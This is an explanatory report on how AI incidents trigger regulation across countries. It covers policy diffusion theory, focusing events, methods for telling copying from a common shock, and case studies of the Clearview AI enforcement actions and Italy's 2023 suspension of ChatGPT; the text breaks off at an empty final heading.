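# How an AI Incident in One Country Leads to Regulation in Others

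## How rules spread between governments, and how copying is recognised

Governments prepare some rules on artificial intelligence (AI) for years and make others within days of a scandal. Several governments often make these hurried rules at about the same time. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all moved to block Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, within six days of one another, after users had it turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation the same week, as Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*.

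The three Asian governments may have responded to one another's decisions, or they may just as well have seen the same pictures and reached the same conclusion separately. Political scientists have methods for distinguishing between these explanations, but they developed most of them by studying subjects such as tobacco ordinances and corporate tax, and the methods work less well on a scandal that lasts two weeks.

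Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's policy choice changes the chance that another government makes a similar choice. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in their *Introduction* to a set of articles on the worldwide spread of markets and democracy, define international diffusion as national decisions "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". Gilardi (2012) stresses in *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of the field, that the term refers to the process and not to any particular result. Countries can end up with the same law without diffusion because each had the same problem, and diffusion can lead to different laws when each country rewrites the idea it borrowed.

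A trigger is the AI incident, report or disclosure that starts a series of official responses. A regulatory wave is a set of similar official actions by several jurisdictions within a short time after one trigger, whatever the cause of the similarity. The first mover is the first jurisdiction to take a given kind of action. Copycat regulation is the part of a wave that would not have happened, or would have taken a different form, without another government's earlier action. For example, a regulator that would have opened an inquiry anyway, but blocked the service outright because a neighbour had just done so, has copied only the block.

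### Learning, competition, emulation and coercion

Most researchers sort the ways in which one government influences another into four mechanisms.

Learning means that officials use what happened elsewhere to estimate what a policy would do at home. Gilardi's example is a smoking ban in bars and restaurants. Ministers considering a ban do not know whether people will smoke less or merely smoke somewhere else, so they compare cigarette consumption before and after the ban in countries that already have one. Rational ministers then move their estimate toward the foreign results, further when those results agree with one another and less far when the ministers already held a firm view. In practice, ministers have little time and take shortcuts, such as looking only at neighbouring countries or at a single famous success.

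Competition means keeping up with rivals for money or markets, and corporate tax is a standard example. A country that cuts its rate may draw investment away from others, which then have a reason to cut theirs whatever they think of the policy. Competition can also make rules stricter. When California tightened its car emission standards in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, manufacturers had to comply or lose a large market. Firms that have already paid to meet a strict standard have a reason to want their home government to adopt it too.

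Emulation is following a respected peer because of who the peer is. Simmons and colleagues point to International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. On this reading, poorer governments signed because signing such treaties is what a modern state does. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, call the same thing imitation. They distinguish it from learning, in which the follower looks at the action and its results rather than at who took it. In their examples, a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone burned by it has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did has imitated.

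Under coercion, a government adopts a rule because a more powerful government or institution pressures it to. American states raised their legal drinking ages under a federal threat to withhold highway money, and the International Monetary Fund attaches conditions to its loans. Gilardi would rather leave coercion out of the definition of diffusion, since the pressure comes from above rather than from equals, but includes it because so many colleagues do. The strength of its effect is also in doubt, because governments sometimes welcome outside pressure as cover for an unpopular reform they already wanted. A minister's statement that "we had no choice" is therefore weak evidence of coercion.

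The four ways rules spread overlap. Shipan and Volden observe that when a city restricts smoking in restaurants, its neighbours can learn from the policy, their competitive position changes, and they have a model to imitate.

How quickly each mechanism can work is easier to establish, and it matters for AI scandals. Within a week of a country blocking a chatbot, officials elsewhere can learn that the block was legally possible, that the company did not immediately win in court and that voters did not object. They cannot yet learn whether it reduced the harm. Shipan and Volden likewise note that information about how to get a policy adopted is complete on the day of adoption, while evidence about its effects may take months or years. Any copying within a wave that lasts days is therefore likely to be emulation or learning about how to get a policy adopted. Governments that emulate others pay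 no attention to a policy's effects, which is one reason poor policies can spread as readily as good ones.

### The antismoking laws of 675 American cities

Shipan and Volden's study is among the clearest attempts to examine all four mechanisms at once, using a separate measure for each. They followed the 675 American cities with at least 50,000 inhabitants from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each first passed three kinds of law: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and limits on young people's access to tobacco. For each kind of law, they examined what raised or lowered the odds that a city without the law would pass it in a given year.

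| Mechanism | What Shipan and Volden measured | Change in a city's odds of passing its own law |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already living under such city laws | 49% higher for every 10 points |
| Competition | Population of cities within 10 miles that lacked the law, relative to the city's own population | 33% lower for a typical (one standard deviation) increase |
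| Imitation | Whether the nearest bigger city already had the law | About three times as high |
| Coercion | Whether the state had passed a similar law | 26% lower, and 94% lower if the state barred local rules |

Competition made cities surrounded by towns without a smoking ban hesitate to adopt one, because restaurant owners feared that smokers would drive to the next town. Coercion also worked against adoption here, because state governments, often at the urging of the tobacco industry, used their power to stop cities from going further.

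These figures come from testing each mechanism alone, which makes each look stronger than it is. When Shipan and Volden tested all four together, every mechanism still had a detectable effect, but the imitation estimate fell by more than half, leaving the odds of adoption about 60% higher when the nearest bigger city had acted. Much of the apparent imitation was learning from cities in general, including the bigger neighbour. Studies that test a single mechanism will tend to overstate its effect for the same reason.

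They then repeated the calculation with the influences measured two years earlier. The estimates for learning and competition shrank by less than a quarter, while the one for imitation dropped by nearly half and barely passed a lenient statistical test. Imitation's faster decline fits the idea that a city copies its bigger neighbour promptly or moves on to something else. Larger cities learned more from others, worried less about losing business and imitated less.

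These findings carry over only partly to national governments facing an AI scandal, because the cities shared a country, a language and a legal tradition, and had 25 years to act. Shipan and Volden also measured learning indirectly, by how much opportunity a city had to learn from others, and did not check whether officials had looked at the evidence. They defend this measure on the ground that antismoking laws turned out to work and that cities rarely repealed them, but a newly imposed chatbot ban has no such record. Even so, two findings seem to apply to national governments. Several mechanisms usually operate together, and imitation acts early or not at all.

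### Focusing events and policy windows

Diffusion research explains why one government might follow another. A second body of research starts from domestic events and explains why a government acts at a particular moment.

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that three things develop more or less separately in any government: the problems people recognise, the solutions experts have worked out, and the political mood. A policy advances when the three come together, in a short period he called a policy window. Crises, accidents and persistent advocates with a proposal ready can all open one. Officials rarely invent a solution while the window is open, because attention moves on before they finish, so the proposals that succeed tend to be ones already written.

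Kingdon coined the term focusing event for a crisis that pushes a problem onto the agenda, and Thomas Birkland gave it a definition that researchers can apply. Under that definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of harm, with the damage concentrated on a place or community. It must also be "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously". Birkland developed the definition by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the book *After Disaster*. A scandal over sexual images made by a chatbot easily fits most of it, but slower harms fit badly. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that even COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense, because it arrived gradually and experts had expected something like it.

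Birkland uses the term "potential focusing events" because nobody can tell beforehand which events will have an effect. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it studied changed the dominant issues in their field, and that interest groups often tried to widen or contain the argument. A change in what is debated does not necessarily lead to a change in the law. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the United States Congress broke a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get enormous attention but seldom lead to legislation, partly because each side promotes its own account of the cause. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) draws on Birkland's work to identify the conditions that help: existing public interest in the field, clarity about what caused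 the harm, and organised groups ready to mobilise.

These conditions are all domestic, so they can fully explain a wave of regulation even if no government influenced another. Suppose that a dozen countries each have a worried public, a women's rights organisation with a draft bill and a regulator with suitable powers. A single scandal gives all twelve governments a brief opportunity to act, so they act at nearly the same time or not at all. The resulting wave looks just like one caused by governments copying each other.

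Both accounts can be true. DeLeo and colleagues note research on floods in which the accumulated experience of nearby jurisdictions seemed to influence what a government did while its own window for action was open. On that view, the event determines when a government acts, and its neighbours' experience helps shape what it does.

### Why similar timing does not prove copying

A common shock is an event that hits many governments at once. Governments may respond to it in similar ways without influencing each other, just as people on a street all open umbrellas when it rains. An AI scandal is close to a pure case, since a chatbot runs on the same servers for users in a hundred countries and its offending output reaches newsrooms worldwide on the same day. Birkland's requirement that everyone learn of the event simultaneously comes close to describing a common shock, which makes copying hard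 to recognise.

At an 1889 lecture comparing marriage customs across many peoples, the statistician Francis Galton objected that some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original" and useless as separate evidence. Researchers who study diffusion still call this Galton's problem. Galton worried that researchers would miss borrowing that had happened. With AI scandals it is easier to make the opposite mistake and see borrowing that didn't happen, because news reports list the governments in order, which looks like a chain of influence.

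Simmons and colleagues therefore take as their null hypothesis that each government chose independently, an assumption researchers keep unless the data contradict it. To establish diffusion, researchers have to show that domestic conditions and the shared shock cannot fully explain the pattern.

The standard tool for this is event history analysis, which estimates the chance that something happens at a given time to someone to whom it has not happened yet. For a regulatory wave, in plain notation:

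chance that government *i* acts on day *t* = *a* + *b* × *X(i)* + *s* × *S(t)* + *c* × *N(i, t)*

Here *a* is a baseline. *X(i)* stands for the government's own traits, for example whether it has a regulator with blocking powers. *S(t)* is the strength of the shock on day *t*. *N(i, t)* is the number of the government's peers that acted before day *t*. The letters *b*, *s* and *c* are weights that the researcher estimates from the data, and *c* is the one that measures diffusion. If *c* is zero, governments ignore each other. Once a government has acted it drops out of the calculation, as the cities did in Shipan and Volden's study. (They passed the sum through a formula that keeps the result between 0 and 100%, a detail that does not change the idea.)

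An invented example shows what the model can and cannot detect. It has 20 governments that are able to act. In scenario A, each has a 10% chance of acting on any day, regardless of what the others do. In scenario B, the daily chance starts at 2% and rises by 2 percentage points for every government that has already acted. The table gives daily averages, and each day's chance in B is based on the average number of governments that have already acted.

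| Day | New adopters, A | New adopters, B | Total so far, A | Total so far, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 10.4 | 7.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 |

After ten days A has about 13 adopters and B about 14, so the totals don't help tell them apart. (The shortcut somewhat overstates B's total. A full calculation, which allows for waves in which nobody goes first for several days, gives an average between 11 and 12.) The timing of adoption differs much more. In A, adoption is fastest on day one, when two governments act, and then slows because fewer remain. In B, it starts at 0.4 governments on day one, speeds up and peaks around day nine. A slow start followed by a rush is the first half of the S-shaped curve that researchers associate with diffusion.

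The curve alone isn't enough to establish that governments are copying each other, because a third explanation, growing news coverage, can produce the same curve. In B, the average government's daily chance climbs from 2% on day one to about 25% on day ten. If governments ignored each other, but each one's chance climbed along that same path because news coverage was growing, the averages would be identical. Coverage of a scandal often does grow, as one outlet finds the first cases, others look for local victims, researchers count the images, and by the second week a minister faces the question in parliament. DeLeo and colleagues describe the pattern using the economist Anthony Downs's "issue-attention cycle", in which concern jumps suddenly and declines later as the costs of a solution become clear.

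Researchers know about this weakness but have not always dealt with it. *Duration Dependence, Functional Form, and Corrected Standard Errors*, a methodological article that reanalyses data on the spread of state lotteries, criticises studies of policy diffusion for largely ignoring a baseline chance that changes over time. Shipan and Volden allowed for it by giving each year its own baseline. The same fix for an AI scandal would give each day its own baseline. But if every government counts the same peers, *N* is practically the same for all of them on any given day, so the calculation cannot separate the effect of other governments having already acted from the effect of the day itself.

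Researchers can help separate copying from a shared reaction to the same event by comparing governments with different peers. The usual technique, which Gilardi describes, is to weight every other country by how closely it is connected to the one under study, for example through trade or a shared border or language. All governments see the same headlines, but only some have a close partner that has acted. If those governments move sooner, diffusion becomes the more plausible explanation. In a study of 182 countries that Gilardi treats as a model for later work, governments were more likely to change their rules on international finance when their competitors for capital had done so, and also when countries with the same dominant religion had. Close partners resemble each other, though, and similar countries may react alike to the same scandal. For example, the Lowy Institute's *What the Grok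 bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance*, a commentary from an Australian think tank, attributes the similarity of the three decisions to block Grok largely to similar political incentives and the three states' earlier experience of blocking websites.

Twenty governments over ten days is also very little data compared with the more than 32,000 observations Shipan and Volden had. A statistical result from a single wave of AI rules would be suggestive at best.

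### Documents, wording and contacts

Better evidence comes from looking at how particular governments reached their decisions, which qualitative researchers call process tracing.

Official texts sometimes cite what another government did. This is the easiest evidence to find, but it needs care because officials can use a foreign precedent to justify a decision they have already made. Gilardi quotes an envoy of the Dalai Lama on the months after Barack Obama postponed a meeting with him. Other governments asked to be let off too, pointing out that even the United States was "shying away". The envoy thought they were using Obama as an excuse. A citation proves that officials knew about the foreign action, but not that they would have acted differently without it. The date of the first internal draft, if it ever becomes public, is more informative than the citation.

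Copied wording is strong evidence that one government borrowed from another. A clear example is a Venezuelan list of tax havens, which Gilardi describes from earlier research. Venezuelan officials copied Mexico's legislation so closely that their text referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature and to the Mexican constitution. Because Mexico's list included Venezuela, Venezuela listed itself as a tax haven. Copying is usually less obvious, and the signs may be an unusual definition, an odd threshold or the same exceptions in the same order. Two countries' laws can also share wording because they have a common source, such as a treaty that both implement. And a government can adopt a general idea from abroad without its wording, so comparing texts will miss that influence.

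The third kind of trace is recorded contact, such as meetings between regulators, joint statements, and letters asking a foreign authority for its file. Gray's 1973 study of the American states, cited by Simmons and colleagues, found more diffusion where contact among officials was more intense. Contact shows that one government had a way to influence another. It is most persuasive as evidence when it comes before the decision and is followed by a change of course.

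Research on AI policy gives a reason to require direct evidence of copying. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared AI registers, the public lists that governments keep of the AI systems they use, with 8,368 entries covering 72 countries. It found no significant sign that registers set up within two years of each other were more alike than those set up further apart, although registers have spread quickly and their shared name suggests a shared model. Das and Guha add that even a strong resemblance would have proved little, since officials who face the same administrative problem with the same limited vocabulary will write similar forms. They argue that researchers need evidence of a relationship between the adopters, such as a borrowed template or technical assistance, to identify how a policy spread.

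### What governments do, and who in Europe may do it

Counting a wave also requires deciding which actions are similar. Shipan and Volden sorted antismoking laws into three broad groups, because a single group would have hidden real differences and treating every variant as a separate policy would have left almost nothing to compare. For AI incidents, four groups cover most government actions.

An investigation is a formal inquiry into whether a company broke existing rules. It takes few resources, needs no new powers and leaves the service running, so several authorities opening one in the same week is little evidence of copying. A suspension is a temporary official order that stops a service from operating, or from processing data, in a jurisdiction. Only some regulators have the legal power to order one, and the government risks a lawsuit and annoyed users. A ban on official devices forbids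 public employees to install an app on government telephones and computers, as the European Commission, Canada and Britain did with the video app TikTok in February and March 2023. A government can impose one by internal instruction because it is acting as an employer, and the public can still use the app. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It usually takes months or years, so legislators have time to study foreign texts, and researchers can look for borrowing in the drafts, hearings and amendments.

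Comparing an investigation in one country with a statute in another is not very informative. A government can also take several of these steps in turn, and may be among the first to take one and late to take the next.

In the European Union, a further rule affects how many governments act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is one privacy law for all member states, but national data protection authorities enforce it, such as Italy's Garante and Ireland's Data Protection Commission. A company that handles personal data across several member states could in principle face the authorities of all of them over the same conduct. The GDPR prevents this with an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. If the company has a main establishment in the EU, the authority in that country leads the investigation and drafts the decision. The main establishment is usually the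 company's central administration in the EU, or another EU office if that office takes the decisions about the data. The other authorities concerned can comment and object, and if they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute. Many large American technology firms have their main establishment in Ireland and so answer mainly to the Irish authority.

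Under this arrangement, an authority can still keep a purely local case and, in an emergency, order provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. The arrangement covers only data protection law, so a prosecutor or a consumer agency can act regardless.

A company without an establishment in the EU gets no such protection. The GDPR still applies to it if it offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Each national authority can investigate it, fine it or order it to stop, one after another or at the same time. Newer AI companies from the United States and China have often been in this position when their products first caused trouble in Europe.

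This can mislead anyone trying to detect copying. After one scandal, a single Irish investigation may represent the concerns of two dozen authorities that have passed their complaints to Dublin. After another, equally serious, eight authorities may issue eight orders with similar reasoning because they apply the same articles of the same regulation. Only the second response looks like regulation spreading from country to country, but the two may differ only because the company in the first case had opened an office in Dublin.

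## Data protection cases against Clearview AI since 2020

Clearview AI, a New York company, has no office in the European Union, so the GDPR's one-stop shop does not apply to it and each national data protection authority can bring its own case. Between 2022 and 2024 the authorities of Italy, Greece, France, Austria and the Netherlands all ruled that it had broken the GDPR. Regulators in Canada, Australia and Britain reached similar conclusions under their own laws.

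Clearview sells a search engine for faces. It works in four steps, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). A program visits public web pages and copies every picture with a face in it, along with its source link. A neural network turns each face into 512 numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar numbers. The customer, usually a police force, uploads a photograph of an unknown person. The software compares it with the database and returns the matching pictures with links to their source pages. Clearview stressed that it stores no names, but a link to a social media profile often supplies one. Pictures also stay in the database after their owners delete the originals.

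Clearview deliberately kept its work secret until a New York Times investigation exposed it in January 2020, according to *Digital Rights alliance file legal complaints across Europe* (2021), a statement by the Austrian privacy group noyb. More reports in February showed that Canadian police forces had tried the tool. The coverage, which revealed an ongoing practice rather than a sudden accident, prompted regulators to act. They applied existing privacy laws at the pace of ordinary casework.

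### Investigations within months, rulings after years

In February 2020, one federal and three provincial privacy offices in Canada opened separate cases, which they then merged. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and its Australian counterpart announced a joint investigation that July, according to Decision Marketing's *Clearview AI whacked with multiple GDPR complaints*. The head of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, ordered an inquiry on 26 August. The earliest ruling came one year after the newspaper report, and the latest more than four years after it.

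| Ruling | Main legal grounds | Orders | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, February 2021 | No consent; inappropriate purpose | Recommendations to stop serving Canada, stop collecting and delete | None |
| Australia, October 2021 | Sensitive data taken without consent and by unfair means | Stop collecting, delete | None |
| Italy, February 2022 | No legal basis; unlawful use of biometric data; poor information; no EU representative | Stop, delete, appoint a representative | €20 million |
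| Britain, May 2022 | Collection without a lawful reason | Stop, delete | £7.5 million |
| Greece, July 2022 | Largely the same as Italy | Stop, delete | €20 million |
| France, October 2022 | No legal basis; ignored requests for access and erasure; no cooperation | Stop, delete | €20 million, later €5.2 million more |
| Austria, May 2023 | No legal basis; unlawful use of biometric data; no EU representative | Delete the complainant's data, appoint a representative | None |
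| Netherlands, May 2024 | Largely the same as Italy | Four orders to end the violations, with penalties of up to €5.1 million | €30.5 million |

Clearview mainly argued that it needed nobody's permission because the pictures were already public. The Canadian privacy regulators replied that the legal exception for public information covers sources such as directories and registries, not social media pages. They also judged that a reasonable person would not accept the mass collection of facial images for profit, so consent could not have made it lawful.

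The GDPR allows anyone to use personal data only on one of six legal grounds. *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022), a decision by the committee that sets fines for the CNIL, France's data protection authority, found that Clearview had none. The company had not asked for consent, and four other grounds, such as carrying out a contract or a legal duty, clearly did not apply. The sixth, "legitimate interests", counts only if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's. The committee rejected this ground because the collection was highly intrusive and purely commercial, and because people who post a photograph do not expect it to be used for facial recognition.

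Italy's Garante and the Dutch authority also found that Clearview had broken the stricter rules on biometric data, meaning bodily measurements that identify a person. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* describes this breach in the Dutch case. The CNIL did not include that breach in its findings, but it faulted Clearview for ignoring individuals' requests and the CNIL's letters.

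### Joint complaints, shared evidence and citations

On 27 May 2021 four privacy groups filed complaints about Clearview in five countries. Privacy International filed in Britain and France, the Hermes Center in Italy, Homo Digitalis in Greece and noyb in Austria (EDRi, *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, 2021). The groups said they expected the regulators to "join forces". Their complaints brought the same legal argument to five authorities on the same day, whether or not those authorities were in contact.

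Several of the cases began before the complaints. Britain and France had opened their inquiries in the summer of 2020. EDRi's *Italian DPA fines Clearview AI for illegally monitoring and processing biometric data*, which the Hermes Center helped to write, credits the Italian fine mainly to the joint complaint, but the dates suggest a smaller role. The Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Clearview AI* (2022) traces the inquiry to press reports and records that the authority sent Clearview formal charges on 22 April 2021, five weeks before the groups filed together. Greece and Austria are the most likely places for the complaint to have prompted a case, since noyb's own account of the investigations then under way mentions neither country.

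Regulators also cited one another's decisions. The Garante cited a Hamburg ruling as evidence that Clearview held data on people in the EU and to support applying the GDPR to the company. To rebut Clearview's claim that it had no European customers, the Garante cited a Swedish decision about police officers who had used the tool. It also relied on the CNIL's November 2021 order, in part to support its conclusion that it could act alone because the one-stop shop did not apply.

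Sweden's data protection authority ruled on 10 February 2021. On 19 February an association wrote to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, about the Swedish and German cases, and on 9 March the Garante sent Clearview its first questions. This sequence is the best evidence among these cases that enforcement spread from one country to another, but it is modest evidence because the Garante says press reports came before the letter.

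When the CNIL's committee fined Clearview in October 2022, it cited no other authority's ruling on the company, although Italy and Greece had already imposed fines of the same amount. It did use evidence that other European authorities had shared under the GDPR's mutual assistance rules.

The GDPR's cap on fines is a simpler explanation than copying for the three identical fines of €20 million. For such breaches, the cap is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 4% figure is higher only for a company with a turnover above €500 million, and press reports had valued the whole of Clearview at about €130 million in early 2021. Three authorities that each wanted the maximum would have arrived at the same figure without consulting one another.

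The authorities mostly shared evidence and legal reasoning with one another. They had all read the same news, and those in the EU applied the same law, which is enough to explain why they all ruled against Clearview. They may still have influenced when the others ruled or how firmly they argued.

### Unpaid fines and a growing database

The four fines from EU authorities total €90.5 million. The CNIL added another €5.2 million when Clearview ignored its order, according to the legal information service DataGuidance. Clearview had not paid the French or Greek fines by September 2024, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable (*AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning*, 2024). It had not paid the Dutch fine by mid-2025, according to Werner (2024), *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection*, a post on a commercial site updated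 in August 2025.

Regulators can forcibly collect a fine only where the debtor has assets, and Clearview has no subsidiary in Europe, so they would have to persuade an American court to enforce their fines. Clearview told the Garante that proceedings against a company doing no business in Italy would offend American public policy, which is a ground on which American courts can refuse to enforce foreign judgments. Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024) reported that the company's chief legal officer called the Dutch fine "unenforceable" when it became public. Clearview had not filed an objection, and the Dutch authority said the company had therefore lost its right to appeal.

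Clearview did give up customers. It told the Garante that it had closed the trial accounts of European government agencies in March 2020 and blocked access from European internet addresses. It left Canada in July 2020, during the investigation, after police forces and other organisations there had opened 48 accounts and run thousands of searches. It also removed references to the GDPR from its privacy policy in the 16 days between the Garante's first letter and Clearview's reply. This change supported its claim to be outside European law but did not protect anyone.

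Clearview kept collecting faces. Its database held more than 3 billion pictures when the Canadian offices reported in February 2021, more than 10 billion when Italy ruled a year later, more than 20 billion when France did, and about 30 billion by September 2024. Clearview would find it hard to delete the pictures of one country's residents even if it were willing, because it does not record which country a picture comes from. It offered the Canadian offices only its "best efforts" to limit the images it could identify as Canadian, on the condition that they suspend their investigation.

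The regulators in these countries agreed on nearly every point of law. Police in Europe and Canada lost access to Clearview's service, but American police can still search a database that includes European and Canadian faces. Matching rulings from several countries can do little to a company that is willing to ignore them and keeps its assets elsewhere, though they would have done much more harm to one that wanted European customers.

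Some authorities targeted parties they could reach more easily than Clearview itself. The Swedish and Finnish regulators proceeded against their own police forces, which Clearview cited in its defence in Italy. The Dutch authority warned Dutch companies against using the service and sought to hold Clearview's leadership personally liable, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, whom authorities could reach if they travelled to Europe.

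American courts can reach the company's assets, but the outcome there is also uncertain. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a nationwide settlement between Clearview and people whose photographs it had used, as Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reported. The judges called the settlement's benefits to the plaintiffs "meager".

### The British dispute over jurisdiction

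Clearview did not send the French committee a defence and let the Dutch deadline for objections pass, but it challenged the British fine in court. So far that case has been only about whether the ICO had the power to impose the fine.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, ruled for Clearview. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, a summary by a London barristers' chambers, the tribunal accepted that the law's territorial scope covers a foreign company like Clearview, but held that Clearview's activities fell outside the law's subject matter. This was because its customers were foreign police and security bodies, and data protection law does not regulate the work of foreign states. The Canadian and French regulators had answered this point briefly, saying that Clearview collects the pictures to make money, whoever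 buys the service.

On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal set that ruling aside and allowed the ICO's appeal on three of four grounds, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft explained. The monitoring test for foreign companies requires only that their use of data be "related to" monitoring, and the judges held that the company need not do the monitoring itself. Clearview meets the test because it gathers pictures that its clients use to monitor people. In December the tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

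The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The three issues are whether Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign states exempts it from the law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The group that filed the British complaint in 2021, Privacy International, has joined the case on the ICO's side. It argues that only governments can claim the protection owed to governments, and that the appeal fails outright if Clearview itself does the monitoring.

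Clearview denies that its technology monitors behaviour and says that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It has so far stayed in business despite similar orders from France and the Netherlands because it has not obeyed them. If the ICO wins, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has not yet considered whether Clearview broke the law.

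## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

A data leak on 20 March 2023 led Italy's Garante to issue an order ten days later against OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI then withdrew the service from Italy for four weeks. The Garante acted much faster than the authorities that pursued Clearview AI, which took between one and four years to rule. Other privacy authorities on three continents looked into ChatGPT in the following months, but none ordered a suspension.

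Any EU data protection authority could have ordered a suspension like Italy's. OpenAI had no recognised main establishment in the EU until February 2024, so until then each national authority could act alone, as several had against Clearview. Because the other authorities had the same law and power and had just seen Italy act, this is a good case for testing whether regulators copy one another.

### From the leak to the order

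On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations in place of their own. OpenAI confirmed that users might also have seen strangers' names and email addresses, along with the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the Italian case, traces the inquiry to press reports about this leak.

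The Garante's president issued the order on 30 March. A panel of four members normally makes the Garante's decisions, but its internal rules let the president act alone when a matter is too urgent to wait for a meeting. The president's measure lapses unless the panel ratifies it at its next meeting, which must take place within 30 days. The panel ratified this one on 8 April. The GDPR gives every data protection authority in the EU the power to limit or ban a company's use of personal data. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, while the investigation was still at a preliminary stage. Disobeying it could have led to a fine or, under Italian law, up to two years in prison.

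The Garante (2023) gave four grounds:

- OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data.
- It had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT gave false information about people, which breaches the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.
- OpenAI did not check ages, although its own terms reserved the service for people of 13 and over, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

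The Garante mentioned the leak only in the public statement that accompanied the order, not among the four grounds (English text in CR-online's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*). The leak triggered the order, but the four grounds concerned practices that dated from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

The Garante forbade OpenAI to process the data of people in Italy but did not order anyone to block a website. A chatbot cannot answer users without processing what they type, so OpenAI cut off access from Italy. The company also told the Garante that it would cooperate immediately, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a body that tracks media law.

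### Nine conditions and a return

On Monday 3 April, the first working day after the block began, OpenAI offered to meet the Garante. Its managers spoke with the Garante's panel by video two days later, and by the end of the week the company had asked the authority to lift the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The service would return if OpenAI met the first seven by 30 April, and the last two had later deadlines. The table merges the two conditions about objecting to the use of data.

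| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice on how it uses personal data to train its models | 30 April | Published a privacy policy covering training |
| Show the notice before sign-up and to returning users | 30 April | Linked it on the home, log-in and sign-up pages, and in a window for existing users |
| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data | 30 April | Added forms for objecting, deleting data and opting out of training |
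| Let people correct false output about themselves, or delete the data if correction is impossible | 30 April | Offered the deletion form and an email address, and said it was still researching correction |
| Stop citing a contract as the legal ground for training on users' data | 30 April | Switched to "legitimate interests" |
| Ask users' ages and turn away minors | 30 April | Refused under-13s; asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
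| Submit a plan for real age checks, to start by 30 September | 31 May | Proposed several methods, then chose a specialist firm, Yoti |
| Run a public information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran a newspaper interview and advertisements without prior agreement |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and reopened ChatGPT in Italy the same day. Two of its changes fell short of what the Garante had asked for. In its press release, *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante had told OpenAI to make new users declare that they were over 18, but a 15-year-old could sign up by ticking a box about parental consent. People also could not have false statements about themselves corrected, because OpenAI did not know how to do this reliably. The Garante still welcomed the changes and pressed for the remaining two conditions, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's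 Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

The information campaign went badly. OpenAI placed an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in *La Repubblica*, bought space in that paper and in *La Stampa*, and proposed a joint video. The Garante objected that it had approved none of this. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages, but in June the authority replied that the newspaper and television plans fell short of its expectations. It also refused to let the campaign use its logo. Age checks went more smoothly. In September OpenAI told the Garante that Yoti would verify users by identity document or estimate their age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years.

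### What other governments did

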